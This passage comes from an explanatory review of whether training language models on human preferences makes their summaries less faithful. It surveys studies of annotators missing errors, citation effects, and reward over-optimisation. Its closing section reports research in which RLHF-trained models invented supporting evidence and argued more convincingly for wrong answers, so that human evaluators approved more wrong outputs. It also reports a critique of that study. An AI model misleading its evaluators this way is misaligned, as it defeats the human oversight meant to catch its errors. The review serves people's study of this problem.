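Product descriptions add to the problem because they are supposed to be persuasive. A summary should be as confident as its source. It should say the pool "will close" if the council has voted to close it, but "may close" if one councillor has only proposed it. Assertiveness does the most damage when a summary drops a qualification, as one of OpenAI's models did with the airline's claim. An annotator caught that error, but the crowdworkers' results suggest that others could miss it.

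The researchers plotted each model's average assertiveness against its average quality to see whether preference training increases assertiveness. At the same quality score, Llama 2 was the most assertive model and Command 52B the least. They take this as preliminary evidence that RLHF may have increased Llama 2's assertiveness more than its quality.

This is weak evidence because Llama 2 and Command differ in size, developer and training data, any of which could affect tone. Both models had also been trained on human preferences, though only Llama 2's training used RLHF on outputs that it generated as it learned. Llama 2 also followed the style instructions more strongly, which could make it sound unusually assertive when told to be. The paper recommends repeating the comparison with equivalent base models. Until someone does, the correlation with quality is a better reason for concern than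 the comparison with Llama 2. Even a clear rise in assertiveness would not show that a model had become less faithful.

### What changes when annotators have instructions

The study supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. Only one of its three tasks was summarisation, and the published regression pools all three. The how-to task had no source document to misrepresent. The definition of inconsistency, misrepresenting or changing information from the request, also fits extrinsic hallucinations poorly. An invented leisure centre arguably does neither. Some annotators would mark it anyway, while others might call it a factuality error or let it pass.

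More importantly, the people who gave overall scores were free to ignore accuracy. The study therefore measures how much people notice and care about factual errors without being asked to. OpenAI's summarisation annotators worked under different conditions, so the results of Stiennon and colleagues and of Hosking and colleagues can both be right.

Later work sometimes cites the study for a stronger claim. Ye and colleagues write that existing RLHF datasets often overlook factuality "despite instructions to annotators to account for it". The first experiment can't show this, because annotators gave overall scores without such instructions, and the researchers collected new ratings rather than examining an existing RLHF dataset. The error marks are stronger evidence, because those annotators were told to look for factual errors and still reported far fewer than the researchers did. But this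 is evidence that people miss errors when checking for them, not that they ignore errors when choosing between outputs.

The other work cited for the claim is *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023), by Wanqi Xue and three colleagues, which appeared at the IJCAI conference in 2024. It studies learning from people whose preferences differ, and most of its references concern robots and games rather than text. Differences between annotators can make a reward model less reliable, but that is a different problem from giving facts too little weight. The paper therefore adds little to the case about summaries.

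The first experiment also gives some evidence that instructions help. Annotators who marked errors before giving an overall score produced scores that correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than the other group's scores did. They also rated MPT above Falcon, 3.77 to 3.66, while the uninstructed group had rated Falcon higher. People seem to have given errors more weight after looking for them.

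Part of that increase would have appeared anyway, because the same person marked the errors and gave the score. Someone who wrongly believed a response was false would mark an error and also lower the score. Falcon also had more formatting and relevance errors than MPT, so the change in order can't be attributed to factual errors alone. Still, the change fits the remedies Hosking and colleagues propose, which include clearer instructions and a selected group of trained, well-motivated annotators.

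### Citations that do not support the claim

The models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier. More recent evidence comes from systems that search the web and cite their sources. Readers can check a claim by opening its citation, but the citation can also make the claim look reliable to those who don't.

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) set up a public website where people put questions to two anonymous search-based models and voted for the better response. They collected more than 12,000 votes on 13 models between March and May 2025. In a Bradley–Terry model that included features of the responses, longer responses were more likely to win (coefficient 0.33), as were responses with more citations (0.21).

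For about 800 conversations, the team used a language model to split responses into claims and judge whether the page cited for each claim supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. The irrelevant category included some claims that went slightly beyond the page's content, much like an extrinsic hallucination in a summary. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. On the paper's normalised scale, one extra unit of either would raise a response's predicted chance of beating an otherwise equal rival from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no statistically significant effect.

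Irrelevant citations were thus associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may influence users, but stress that the analysis is correlational. A thorough response will tend to have more citations of every kind, and people may have voted for its thoroughness. An automated system labelled the citations, and the result for contradicting citations doesn't establish that users tolerate contradictions. Unsupported claims are also easier to miss here than in summarisation, because these users would have had to open the links to check them, while annotators of summaries have the source at hand.

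Trained researchers seem to behave differently. *SciArena* (2025) describes a similar platform for questions about scientific literature. Its initial 20,832 votes came from 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. Supporting citations were associated with winning (coefficient 0.155), while citations that were irrelevant or contradicted the claim were associated with losing (−0.154). Because the analysis combines irrelevant and contradicting citations, the penalty could come largely from the contradictions. A language model (o4-mini) again assigned the labels.

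The contrast between the two platforms supports the view that expertise and training make people more attentive to evidence, but it can't separate the effect of expertise from that of training. The platforms also had different questions and presented citations differently. Neither experiment varied only the citations in a response, which would be the most direct way to find out whether people reward unsupported claims that look well sourced.

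The original analysis of the SciArena votes found a slight preference for more citations, but *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. It reanalyzed 12,249 of the votes, controlling for the length and content of the responses and for the diversity of their citations, meaning how evenly they were spread across sources. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered a response's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar increase in their diversity raised it by 1.8 points. The positive coefficients in Search Arena might also change if the analysis took more account of content.

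In a second dataset, of 169 comparisons, Hou and colleagues found that annotators penalised responses whose in-text citations did not match the reference list, a fault that readers can spot without opening any of the sources. Hou and colleagues did not test whether the citations supported the claims.

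## Whether annotators notice factual errors and how much they count them

Overall preferences can be only weakly related to factual consistency because annotators may miss an error, or notice it but care more about something else. An annotator who picks Summary B of the swimming-pool article may have done either, and the dataset doesn't show which because it records only that B beat A.

Annotators who miss an error need help with checking, such as more time, a shorter source or a tool that points out doubtful claims. Telling them to value accuracy might make them check harder, but it won't change their minds about a claim they still believe is in the article. Annotators who notice an error but give it little weight need different instructions, or a separate question about whether the source supports the summary, so that their answer is recorded apart from their overall verdict. A separate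 question does little about errors that nobody notices.

Preference data can't show whether the larger problem is that annotators miss factual errors or that they deduct too little for the ones they notice. If annotators notice a certain kind of error with probability d and deduct w points when they do, the average deduction is d × w. Noticing 30% of the errors and deducting 2 points each time gives an average of 0.6 points, and so does noticing every error and deducting 0.6 points. A reward model would learn roughly the same penalty in both cases. Telling them apart requires separate evidence about d or w.

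### What OpenAI's comparisons reward

*DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed analysis of what annotators rewarded. It uses a random sample of 5,000 pairs of summaries from the Reddit comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released. GPT-4 broke each summary into small factual claims and checked whether each claim added to or contradicted the post. Each summary was then classed as having no hallucinated facts, one, two or many. GPT-4 also judged whether the summary was fluent and unambiguous, whether it matched the post's style and purpose, and how many of its facts were off the main topic. The researchers used simple counts to measure its length, its coverage of the post and its use of new or complex words.

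Hu and colleagues then ranked these features as if they were players in a league. When annotators preferred one summary, each of its features scored a win over each feature of the other summary. Features that both summaries shared cancelled out. The ranking uses a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which every feature i has a positive strength p, and

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

This is the formula used for reward models, with p in place of e^r. The seven strongest and seven weakest features were as follows.

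| Most favoured | Strength | Least favoured | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the post's intent | .0742 | Many hallucinated facts | .0067 |
| Unambiguous | .0591 | Many off-topic facts | .0100 |
| Matches the post's style | .0499 | Two off-topic facts | .0126 |
| Fluent | .0428 | Minimal coverage of the post | .0130 |
| High coverage of the post | .0395 | Short | .0139 |
| No off-topic facts | .0378 | Two hallucinated facts | .0142 |
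| No hallucinated facts | .0377 | Hallucinated place, time, possessive or quantity | .0160 |

Annotators clearly disliked summaries with many hallucinated facts. The formula gives "none" a .0377 / (.0377 + .0067) chance of beating "many", or about 85%, and a .0377 / (.0377 + .0142) chance of beating "two", or about 73%. "One hallucinated fact" appeared in neither of the paper's top-ten lists, so its strength must lie between .0171 and .0316, the least extreme values on those lists. "None" therefore has a 54% to 69% chance of beating "one". Hu and colleagues conclude that a single hallucinated fact neither helped nor hurt a summary much.

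The left-hand side of the table places intent, clarity, style and fluency ahead of accuracy, but this order isn't a reliable list of priorities. These are yes-or-no features with no opposite in the ranking, so the table doesn't show how much being unclear or having the wrong intent hurts a summary. Summaries with no hallucinated facts are also often compared with summaries that have just one, which lowers the measured strength of "no hallucinated facts". Comparing the two ends of the same scale is fairer. By that measure, hallucination mattered more than length in the Reddit comparisons, where the longest quarter of summaries would beat the shortest about 71% of the time.

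For news, the order changes, and annotators favoured length more strongly than the absence of hallucinated facts. Hu and colleagues also built 1,254 pairs from the overall ratings that OpenAI's annotators gave to CNN/DailyMail summaries. In these pairs, a summary from the longest quarter would beat one from the shortest quarter 94% of the time, while a summary with no hallucinated facts would beat one with many 82% of the time. Having no hallucinated facts ranked only tenth among the favoured features, as it did in a similar set of 2,058 pairs built from Reddit ratings.

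None of these percentages measures the effect of adding an error to an otherwise identical summary, partly because every feature of the preferred summary is credited with wins, whether or not it influenced anyone. In the paper's example, two summaries describe a post by an unemployed computer science graduate. One has seven distinctive features, including two hallucinated facts, and the other has eight, including one hallucinated fact and high coverage. Pairing each feature of one with each feature of the other produces 56 wins for whichever summary is preferred. If annotators preferred the second summary for its coverage, "one hallucinated fact" would still be credited with seven wins.

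Summaries without hallucinations also tended to be more fluent, clearer and closer to the post's style, so part of the apparent penalty for hallucination may be a penalty for bad writing. GPT-4's mistakes probably make the penalty look smaller, because random mistakes mix up accurate and inaccurate summaries. In a manual check, it was 89% accurate at detecting hallucinations. Hu and colleagues admit that their assumption about wins is strong, but they found that meaningless random features did not end up near the top or bottom of the ranking.

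Even exact estimates would fit both explanations. If annotators have a 30% chance of noticing each hallucinated fact, they will notice at least one in 30% of summaries with one such fact, 51% of those with two and 76% of those with four. That would produce a mild penalty for one error and a severe penalty for many, even if annotators rejected every summary in which they saw an error. Annotators who notice every error but forgive a single one would produce the same pattern.

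### How many errors people miss

To measure how often annotators notice errors, researchers need summaries whose errors they already know about. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI asked annotators to summarise one aspect of a passage, first honestly and then with a flaw that would be hard to detect. The writers also recorded what the flaw was. Other annotators, who had not seen the passage before, then listed everything they could find wrong with the summary. They had no time limit and were told to take long enough to cover all possible criticisms at least 90% of the time.

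Annotators found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and 45% of the time when they could also see eight criticisms written by a language model. Both figures have a standard error of five percentage points, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance, but even with help annotators missed more than half of the flaws. The researchers chose fairly long passages, between 2,048 and 3,840 tokens, so that help would make a visible difference. Annotators could skip any part of the text they thought they didn't need.

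Most of the extra detections were genuine. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones, and the number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help. The help did not appreciably change how long annotators took. Annotators found something to criticise in 54% of ordinary model-written summaries without help and in 78% with it.

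Their overall ratings of those model-written summaries also fell, from an average of 5.6 out of 7 to 4.9. This suggests that people rate a summary lower once they know about its flaws, but a list of eight complaints might make any summary look worse. The complaints were also mostly about missing content, and the number of inaccuracies found rose only modestly. A planted flaw could also be an omission, so 27% is not a detection rate for unsupported claims specifically.

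Saunders and colleagues had first tried to help people choose between two summaries, which is closer to how preference data is collected. They took the majority view of five unassisted people as the right answer, although this would be a poor standard for errors that most people overlook. They then tested whether criticisms brought a single person closer to that view. Human-written criticisms produced a statistically significant improvement, but the improvement from model-written ones was small and could have been noise. The researchers dropped the experiment because it needed too much labelling.

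Another way to estimate missed errors is to recheck summaries that people have approved. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, did this with DeFacto, a dataset in which annotators had explained what was wrong with summaries. A language model proposed as many possible errors as it could, and the researchers checked each one against the source. Of 500 summaries that DeFacto labelled consistent, they found errors in 128 and none in 284, and dropped the other 88 because they couldn't decide. So between 26% and 43% of the approved summaries had an error, depending on how one counts the undecided cases.

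Annotators also missed errors in summaries that they correctly rejected. Across the whole dataset, the review raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131. One summary described a darts final between "England's Martin Durrant" and "Australia's Scott Noppert". The annotator objected to the name of the title, which the article didn't give, but didn't mention that the article didn't give Noppert's nationality either. Such details are easy to miss because they sound plausible and nothing in the article contradicts them. DeFacto's purpose may also explain some of the omissions, as the dataset was designed to collect feedback for revising summaries, which doesn't require a complete list of errors.

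The new labels have their own weaknesses. Normally only one person reviewed each summary, though on the 150 summaries that two people reviewed, they agreed 88% of the time. More importantly, Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that the errors the language models they tested most often failed to detect were details that are true but absent from the source. When people replaced such details with false ones of the same kind, 88.1% of the replacements were detected. For example, a model that has learned that the Japanese spacecraft Hayabusa2 landed on Ryugu may not flag that name in a summary of an article that mentions only "an asteroid". The review could therefore have missed more errors of this kind, and a tool of this sort would be least useful for some of the extrinsic hallucinations that people also find hard to spot.

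*Averaging Bias* (2026) extends the check to four benchmarks of human faithfulness labels. It counts a summary as suspicious if people labelled it faithful but five language-model judges all flagged at least one of its sentences. The share of suspicious summaries was 2% on AggreFact-CNN, 7% on DiverSumm, 14% on HaluEval and 40% on AggreFact-Other. An annotator then reviewed up to 25 of these summaries per benchmark and confirmed that 61 of 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful. The rates vary so much between benchmarks that it is hard to give one figure for how many errors people miss. The counts also leave out any error that even one judge failed to flag, and the annotator saw only cases the judges had already agreed on.

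The paper's title suggests a reason other than inattention. Someone who has to give one label to a whole summary may average over its sentences and call it faithful if most of them are. Errors can then count for less even when the question is only about consistency. Asking about each sentence separately should help, but the same problem appeared within sentences, as some that people had labelled faithful contained unsupported claims. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) likewise names the level of detail in the labels as a possible factor. It found signs that language models catch subtle inconsistencies that human annotators overlook, even where the labels came from a majority vote of several experts.

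Subject knowledge may matter as much as care. In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) studied summaries of scientific abstracts at Elicit, which runs a search tool for research papers. They first asked contractors without specialist knowledge to judge the claims, and agreement on unsupported ones was only 38%. They then checked about a hundred claims themselves, with GPT-4's criticisms beside them. They thought they would have missed many of the errors on their own, such as a slight exaggeration of a finding or a hint that two separate results were connected. But they rejected about a third of GPT-4's objections, so an annotator who trusted all of them would have penalised many accurate claims.

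### How reliable human labels of consistency are

If annotators overlooked errors at random, two people judging the same summary would often disagree. Durmus and colleagues found that annotators agreed less on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail, and they take this as a sign that errors are harder for people to catch in heavily rephrased summaries. They also found that invented information (extrinsic hallucination) was more common on XSum, while contradictions were more common on CNN/DailyMail. That fits the idea that people have more trouble catching extrinsic hallucinations, because nothing in the source contradicts them.

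But their measure, the share of annotators who side with the majority, exaggerates the difference between the datasets, because it is bound to be high when nearly every sentence is faithful. On CNN/DailyMail, BERTSUM has a faithfulness score of 95% and agreement of 95%. It is fairer to compare models with similar faithfulness scores. BERTSUM on XSum has a faithfulness score of 61% and agreement of 70%, while BottomUp on CNN/DailyMail has a faithfulness score of 64% and agreement of 76%. The gap in agreement between the datasets is then six points, compared with 25 when BERTSUM is used for both.

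Agreement on XSum was barely distinguishable from chance. If five people judged each sentence, as five did for grammaticality, and each answered "faithful" at random 60% of the time, on average about 70% of them would still be in the majority.

Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Workers with good track records on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged four models' summaries of 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 100 from XSum. When they rated factual consistency from 1 to 5, alpha was 0.04 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.22 on XSum. Alpha was so low on CNN/DailyMail partly because most summaries there got a 4 or 5, which left little real variation to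 agree about.

Workers did not agree with themselves very well either. When 43 of them repeated 860 judgements a week later, their ratings on the five-point scale changed by an average of 0.92. Some of this inconsistency may reflect the pace of the work, since the researchers expected workers to read five articles and rate 20 summaries in about 20 minutes, or one minute per summary.

When the summaries were similar, workers agreed more if they compared them than if they rated them. Alpha rose to 0.16 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.25 on XSum when workers picked the most and least consistent of the four summaries, and to about 0.3 on both when they also scored how far apart those two were. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to collect separate preferences about consistency, because workers can choose between summaries they would have rated the same. However, higher agreement doesn't establish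 that their choices are right.

Average scores can be reliable even when annotators often disagree about single summaries. Tang and colleagues split the annotations in half and compared the four models' scores across the halves. With the best-and-worst method, the correlation was about 0.9 on both datasets. A reward model can benefit in a similar way, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over the thousands of comparisons it learns from. But averaging does not correct for errors that nearly everyone overlooks, and comparing the two halves would not reveal them.

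People can also see errors that aren't there. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers reviewed 108 errors that crowdworkers had marked in texts generated from structured data. They judged only 45.3% of the marks correct, although the workers had passed a qualification task. That task differs from summarising, but a similar problem may affect summaries. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked 176 and 154 errors in the same set of longer texts, but their marks overlapped by only 20% on a strict measure and 34% on a looser one. At least one of them must have missed errors or reported false ones, and probably both did some of each. False alarms penalise faithful summaries, so they weaken the signal in preference data just as missed errors do.

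Annotators can agree closely on factual errors, even when the sources are long. For *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark of summaries of novels, two language-processing researchers marked the sentences that contained hallucinations and explained what was wrong. Their agreement ranged from 0.82 for errors about time to 1.00 for several other categories, including numbers and invented events. The researchers also made the revisions for the benchmark, so they may have known the material far better than an ordinary annotator. Even where they agreed perfectly, they may both have missed the same errors.

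Clear criteria probably help as well. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had two people independently label 300 short answers to general-knowledge questions and got a kappa of 0.81 (another scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The annotators were judging whether the answers were true, could look things up and had no long document to read, so the result is weak evidence about summaries. More relevant here, the study found that language-model judges gave substantially different labels depending on whether they were told to judge faithfulness or truth. A human annotator with vague instructions might likewise accept the leisure centre because she knows that the council really is building one. In that case she has neither missed the error nor discounted it, and the remedy is to define faithfulness in the instructions.

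### Telling missing from discounting

There is good evidence that people miss many errors. In OpenAI's experiment, annotators overlooked most of the planted flaws. In DeFacto, about a quarter or more of the summaries that annotators approved contained mistakes. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers reported far fewer errors than the researchers did. These people were all looking for faults, so annotators who only choose between two summaries may well miss more.

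There is less evidence on how much weight annotators give to the errors they notice. Ratings dropped when annotators saw criticisms, so errors count for something once people know about them. It is much less clear whether a known error usually outweighs better coverage or smoother prose. *DecipherPref* records annotators' choices but not what they had noticed, and most detection studies did not have people choose between summaries.

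An experiment could measure both by varying whether the error is present and whether the annotator knows about it. For pairs like A and B, researchers would prepare two versions of B, with and without the leisure centre. Some annotators would compare A with the accurate version, and others would compare it with the inaccurate one. Half of the second group would first see a note that the article doesn't mention a leisure centre. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

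| Version of Summary B | Annotators who choose B over A |
|---|---|
| Without the leisure centre | 70% |
| With the leisure centre, no note | 65% |
| With the leisure centre and a note | 40% |

In this case the error would lower B's share by 30 points if every annotator knew about it, but it lowers it by only five in ordinary conditions. The other 25 points are lost because annotators miss the error, and help with checking could recover them. The 40% who still choose B despite the note are choosing it for other qualities, and only different instructions or a separate consistency label would address that. If 64% still chose B despite the note, help with checking would achieve almost nothing.

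The note could bias annotators by hinting at what the researchers are interested in. To reduce this, other pairs should carry notes confirming that the source does support a claim. Researchers should ask annotators to list unsupported claims only after they have chosen, because looking for errors beforehand can change the choice. Researchers could also tell some annotators to put accuracy first, to test whether this makes them notice more errors, penalise them more heavily, or both.

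The errors should come mainly from real model output. An editor could remove an unsupported claim from a model's summary and leave the rest alone, giving two versions that differ only in the error. Stiennon and colleagues ran a similar test of whether people preferred edited summaries to the originals, but their edits included other improvements, and people compared the two versions directly, which draws attention to whatever has changed. Researchers would need separate results for extrinsic and intrinsic errors, and for short and long sources. To detect a drop from 70% to 65% reliably, they would need about 1,400 independent judgements for each version.

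## What training on preferences does to factual consistency

Training a model on human preferences can make it produce more factual errors, even if annotators prefer accurate summaries. Training reinforces the qualities annotators prefer, and some of these make errors more likely. For instance, annotators often prefer detailed summaries, which contain more claims that could be wrong. If they value the extra detail more than they dislike the errors they notice, training can make errors more common. The result also depends on how strongly the training optimises the reward.

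### How a preference for accuracy can lead to more errors

The earlier formula for the optimal model under a KL penalty shows how this happens. Without the source and the constant, it is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β),

where ∝ means "proportional to", π₀ is the starting model, and a smaller β means stronger training. To find how often the trained model writes a given kind of summary, multiply its starting share by exp(r/β), do the same for the other kinds, and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.

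In this invented example, a model writes four kinds of summary. Detail earns 1 point, and an error costs w points.

| Kind of summary | Share before training | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 40% | 0 |
| Plain and wrong | 10% | −w |
| Detailed and correct | 25% | 1 |
| Detailed and wrong | 25% | 1 − w |

Before preference training, 35% of the summaries contain an error: a fifth of the plain ones and half of the detailed ones.

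Suppose w is 0.1 and β is 0.5. Detail then multiplies a summary's share by exp(2), about 7.39, while an error multiplies it by exp(−0.2), about 0.82. The four results are 0.40, 0.08, 1.85 and 1.51, which add up to 3.84. The two kinds with errors account for 1.59 of that, so just under 42% of the trained model's summaries contain an error. The same calculation gives these error rates for other values.

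| Penalty for an error | Errors with β = 0.5 | Errors with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 32% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 27% |
| None | 46% | 50% |

With a penalty of 0.1 for errors, annotators choose a correct summary over an equally detailed wrong one 52.5% of the time. Despite this slight preference for accuracy, training with β at 0.5 raises the error rate from 35% to 42%, because the model now writes mostly detailed summaries, which it tends to get wrong. The penalty would have to be about 0.24, nearly a quarter of the reward for detail, to keep the error rate at 35%.

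Stronger training reverses the effect. With β at 0.1, the model writes almost nothing but detailed summaries, so it can raise the reward further only by avoiding errors. Even a penalty of 0.1 then brings the error rate down to 27%. With no penalty, half of the summaries contain errors, the same proportion as among the detailed summaries the model wrote at the start. With a penalty of 0.1, the error rate first rises as β falls, then drops, returning to 35% when β is about 0.16. Two teams with the same annotators could reach opposite conclusions about preference training because one of them trained harder.

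A small penalty for errors is hard to distinguish from no penalty in the preference data. Reliably telling a 52.5% preference for the accurate summary from 50% takes about 3,000 comparisons between summaries that differ only in accuracy. The small penalty has little effect under weak training (42% errors, against 46% with no penalty) but a large one under strong training (27% against 50%). If real errors behave like this, strong training should eventually reduce the kinds that annotators occasionally catch, but not the kinds they never catch.

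The result would be even worse if the reward model gave wrong summaries a small bonus, say 0.1, perhaps because invented details often make a text read more smoothly. With β at 0.1, about 73% of the summaries would then contain errors.

The rewards in the example are fairly close to those that Hu and colleagues' ranking implies for OpenAI's Reddit comparisons. On the same scale, a summary with no hallucinated facts scores roughly 0.2 to 0.8 points higher than one with a single hallucinated fact, and the longest quarter of summaries scores about 0.9 points higher than the shortest quarter. These figures are correlations, so an error by itself may lower the score by less.

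### When the reward stops tracking human preference

In the example, strong training helps only when the reward penalises errors. An actual reward model is estimated from a limited set of comparisons, and strong training makes the summaries it overrates more likely.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an early version of their reward model, varying β so that some stayed close to the SFT model and others moved far from it. Annotators then compared each model's summaries with the reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries, as the reward model predicted. With heavier training, the predicted preference kept rising while the annotators' actual preference fell, and eventually the two were negatively correlated. One model had a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point. Since the summaries had fewer than 48 tokens, training must have made a typical token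 in that model's summaries well over a hundred times more likely than before.

Optimizing for ROUGE has the same problem. In another test, the researchers generated many summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score. Quality peaked earlier, and at a much lower level, when they selected by ROUGE than by the reward model. ROUGE also became less informative as the models improved. It matched annotators' preferences on about 57% of pairs of summaries from the supervised models, but on only about 50% of pairs from a preference-trained model, no better than chance. The reward models still matched annotators' preferences on 62% of the pairs from the preference-trained model.

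A developer can detect this kind of over-optimisation by asking people to compare the summaries, since people can see that they have got worse. But the curve shows overall preference, not accuracy. If annotators give errors little weight, accuracy may start to fall while overall preference is still rising. In that case, a developer who stops training at the peak of human preference will have trained past the point where the model was most faithful.

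### A direct comparison on Reddit posts

Ye and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether preference training makes summaries less faithful. They used several automatic metrics to score summaries of TL;DR posts that three fairly small models wrote before and after RLHF on human preferences. The human labels were overall judgements with no special focus on consistency.

| Model (parameters) | AlignScore, SFT → RLHF | FactCC, SFT → RLHF | BARTScore, SFT → RLHF |
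|---|---|---|---|
| BART (0.4 billion) | 84.9 → 73.1 | 43.2 → 41.5 | −3.48 → −3.95 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 89.6 → 81.5 | 30.9 → 34.1 | −3.69 → −3.59 |
| LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion) | 91.4 → 90.2 | 73.7 → 64.1 | −3.81 → −3.78 |

Higher scores are better for all metrics. BARTScore measures the probability a BART model assigns to the summary given the source, so it reflects fluency as well as how well the source supports the summary.

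AlignScore fell for all three models, but only BART got worse on every metric. For GPT-J, AlignScore fell by eight points while FactCC rose by three. The two metrics also rank the supervised models differently, with GPT-J scoring higher than BART on AlignScore but much lower on FactCC. At least one of them must be a poor measure of factual consistency in these summaries, and Ye and colleagues did not have people check which.

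The LLaMA row also measures something slightly different, because its "SFT" model is Meta's released version, which had already been through RLHF and which the researchers only prompted to summarise. The row therefore compares a general assistant with the same assistant after further preference training on Reddit summaries. For GPT-J, the researchers used an RLHF model that someone else had trained. Each row reflects a single training run, and a different β might have given a different result. The comparison covers only one dataset because the researchers had no human preferences for XSum.

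A second set of results in the paper fits the worked example. Ye and colleagues asked ChatGPT to compare summaries from these models with summaries from versions trained for consistency. RLHF summaries won these comparisons more often than SFT summaries: 59.6% against 52.8% for BART, 57.2% against 53.2% for GPT-J, and 60.8% against 56.6% for LLaMA. ChatGPT often justified its choices by citing the extra detail. The RLHF models therefore did better than the SFT models when ChatGPT judged overall quality, but scored lower on AlignScore. With only 500 posts, the two smaller gaps could easily be chance, although all three go the same way. ChatGPT's instructions also mentioned faithfulness only as a way to choose when neither summary was good.

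### Why the 2020 study found the opposite

In the 2020 study, human accuracy ratings improved after preference training on the same Reddit data. Different preference labels probably don't explain the conflict, because the GPT-J model that Ye and colleagues used is named after OpenAI's summarisation work and may well have been trained on the comparisons that OpenAI released.

The studies' different ways of judging consistency are a more likely explanation. Human annotators miss some errors, especially plausible ones, so they may have rated the preference-trained models too highly. AlignScore may have scored them too low, since it can give a low score to a correct sentence that combines facts from different parts of a post. OpenAI's larger models copied less after preference training, and if GPT-J did the same, its AlignScore could have fallen without any increase in errors. Both biases would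 widen the gap between the two studies' results, so the true change could lie between them.

Model size probably matters too. The smaller of OpenAI's two reward models was much easier to fool, and BART has fewer than a third as many parameters as that model. The clearest decline in the newer study was therefore in BART, the model least like OpenAI's. The metrics gave conflicting results for GPT-J, which is closest in size.

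The two studies also generated their summaries differently. OpenAI's models always picked the most probable next token (greedy decoding), whereas Ye and colleagues used beam search, which tracks several partial summaries at once and returns the most probable complete one. Beam search raised the supervised models' AlignScore from 80.6 to 84.9 for BART and from 83.6 to 89.6 for GPT-J. Even with beam search, the RLHF models scored below the supervised models with greedy decoding, so the decoding method is unlikely to explain the whole decline. It might explain much of the decline for GPT-J, whose RLHF score of 81.5 is only 2.1 points below the supervised model's greedy score, because beam search may help a model less if preference training has concentrated its probability on fewer words.

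Length may also have contributed, if preference training made the summaries longer in the newer study as it did in 2020. AlignScore is an average, so extra sentences lower it only if they have less support than the rest.

For short posts like these, the human ratings deserve more weight, because trained annotators penalised misleading implications that an entailment metric can miss. Still, the newer results suggest that the same general method can fail with smaller models or a weaker reward model. OpenAI released its annotators' ratings, so running AlignScore on the summaries they rated would be an easy way to learn more. If AlignScore scored the preference-trained summaries lower where annotators had scored them higher, the conflict would come mainly from the difference between human ratings and the metric.

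### Do models learn to make errors that people miss?

Preference training could also make errors harder to spot. A model rewarded for human approval can score higher either by being right more often or by being wrong more convincingly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on reading questions and programming problems in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Neither task is summarisation, but the reading task is close, because evaluators had to check a model's claims against a long text.

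Each question concerned a passage of about 5,000 tokens and had two possible answers. A model based on Llama 2 7B chose an answer and argued for it. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, far too little time to read the passage. The researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model that imitated human judgements on this task, and another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers.

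For programming, ten experienced students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. This part of the training used no preference data. The reward depended on whether a program passed the problem's two easiest tests, which were meant to imitate the simple checks the students had used in a pilot.

After RLHF, evaluators approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more outputs, while the models' accuracy hardly changed. On problems that a model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted the wrong output much more often afterward.

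| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The reading models invented evidence from the passage both before and after RLHF. In a summary, this would be unfaithful. Before training, the inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the arguments sometimes contradicted themselves. After training, the arguments were more coherent. In one case, a trained model produced quotations full of statistics, and the evaluator agreed with the wrong answer because of them. The evaluators had not become careless. Those judging the reading answers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code.

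The training behind these results had serious flaws, so they support the pessimistic view less strongly than they appear to. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut each story off so early that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

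Chandna and colleagues then gave the whole story to both the model and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1 and asked the model to reason before answering. This time RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model and cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text. The missing text does explain why the model learned so little about the stories, but the choice of model or prompt must also have affected the original result.

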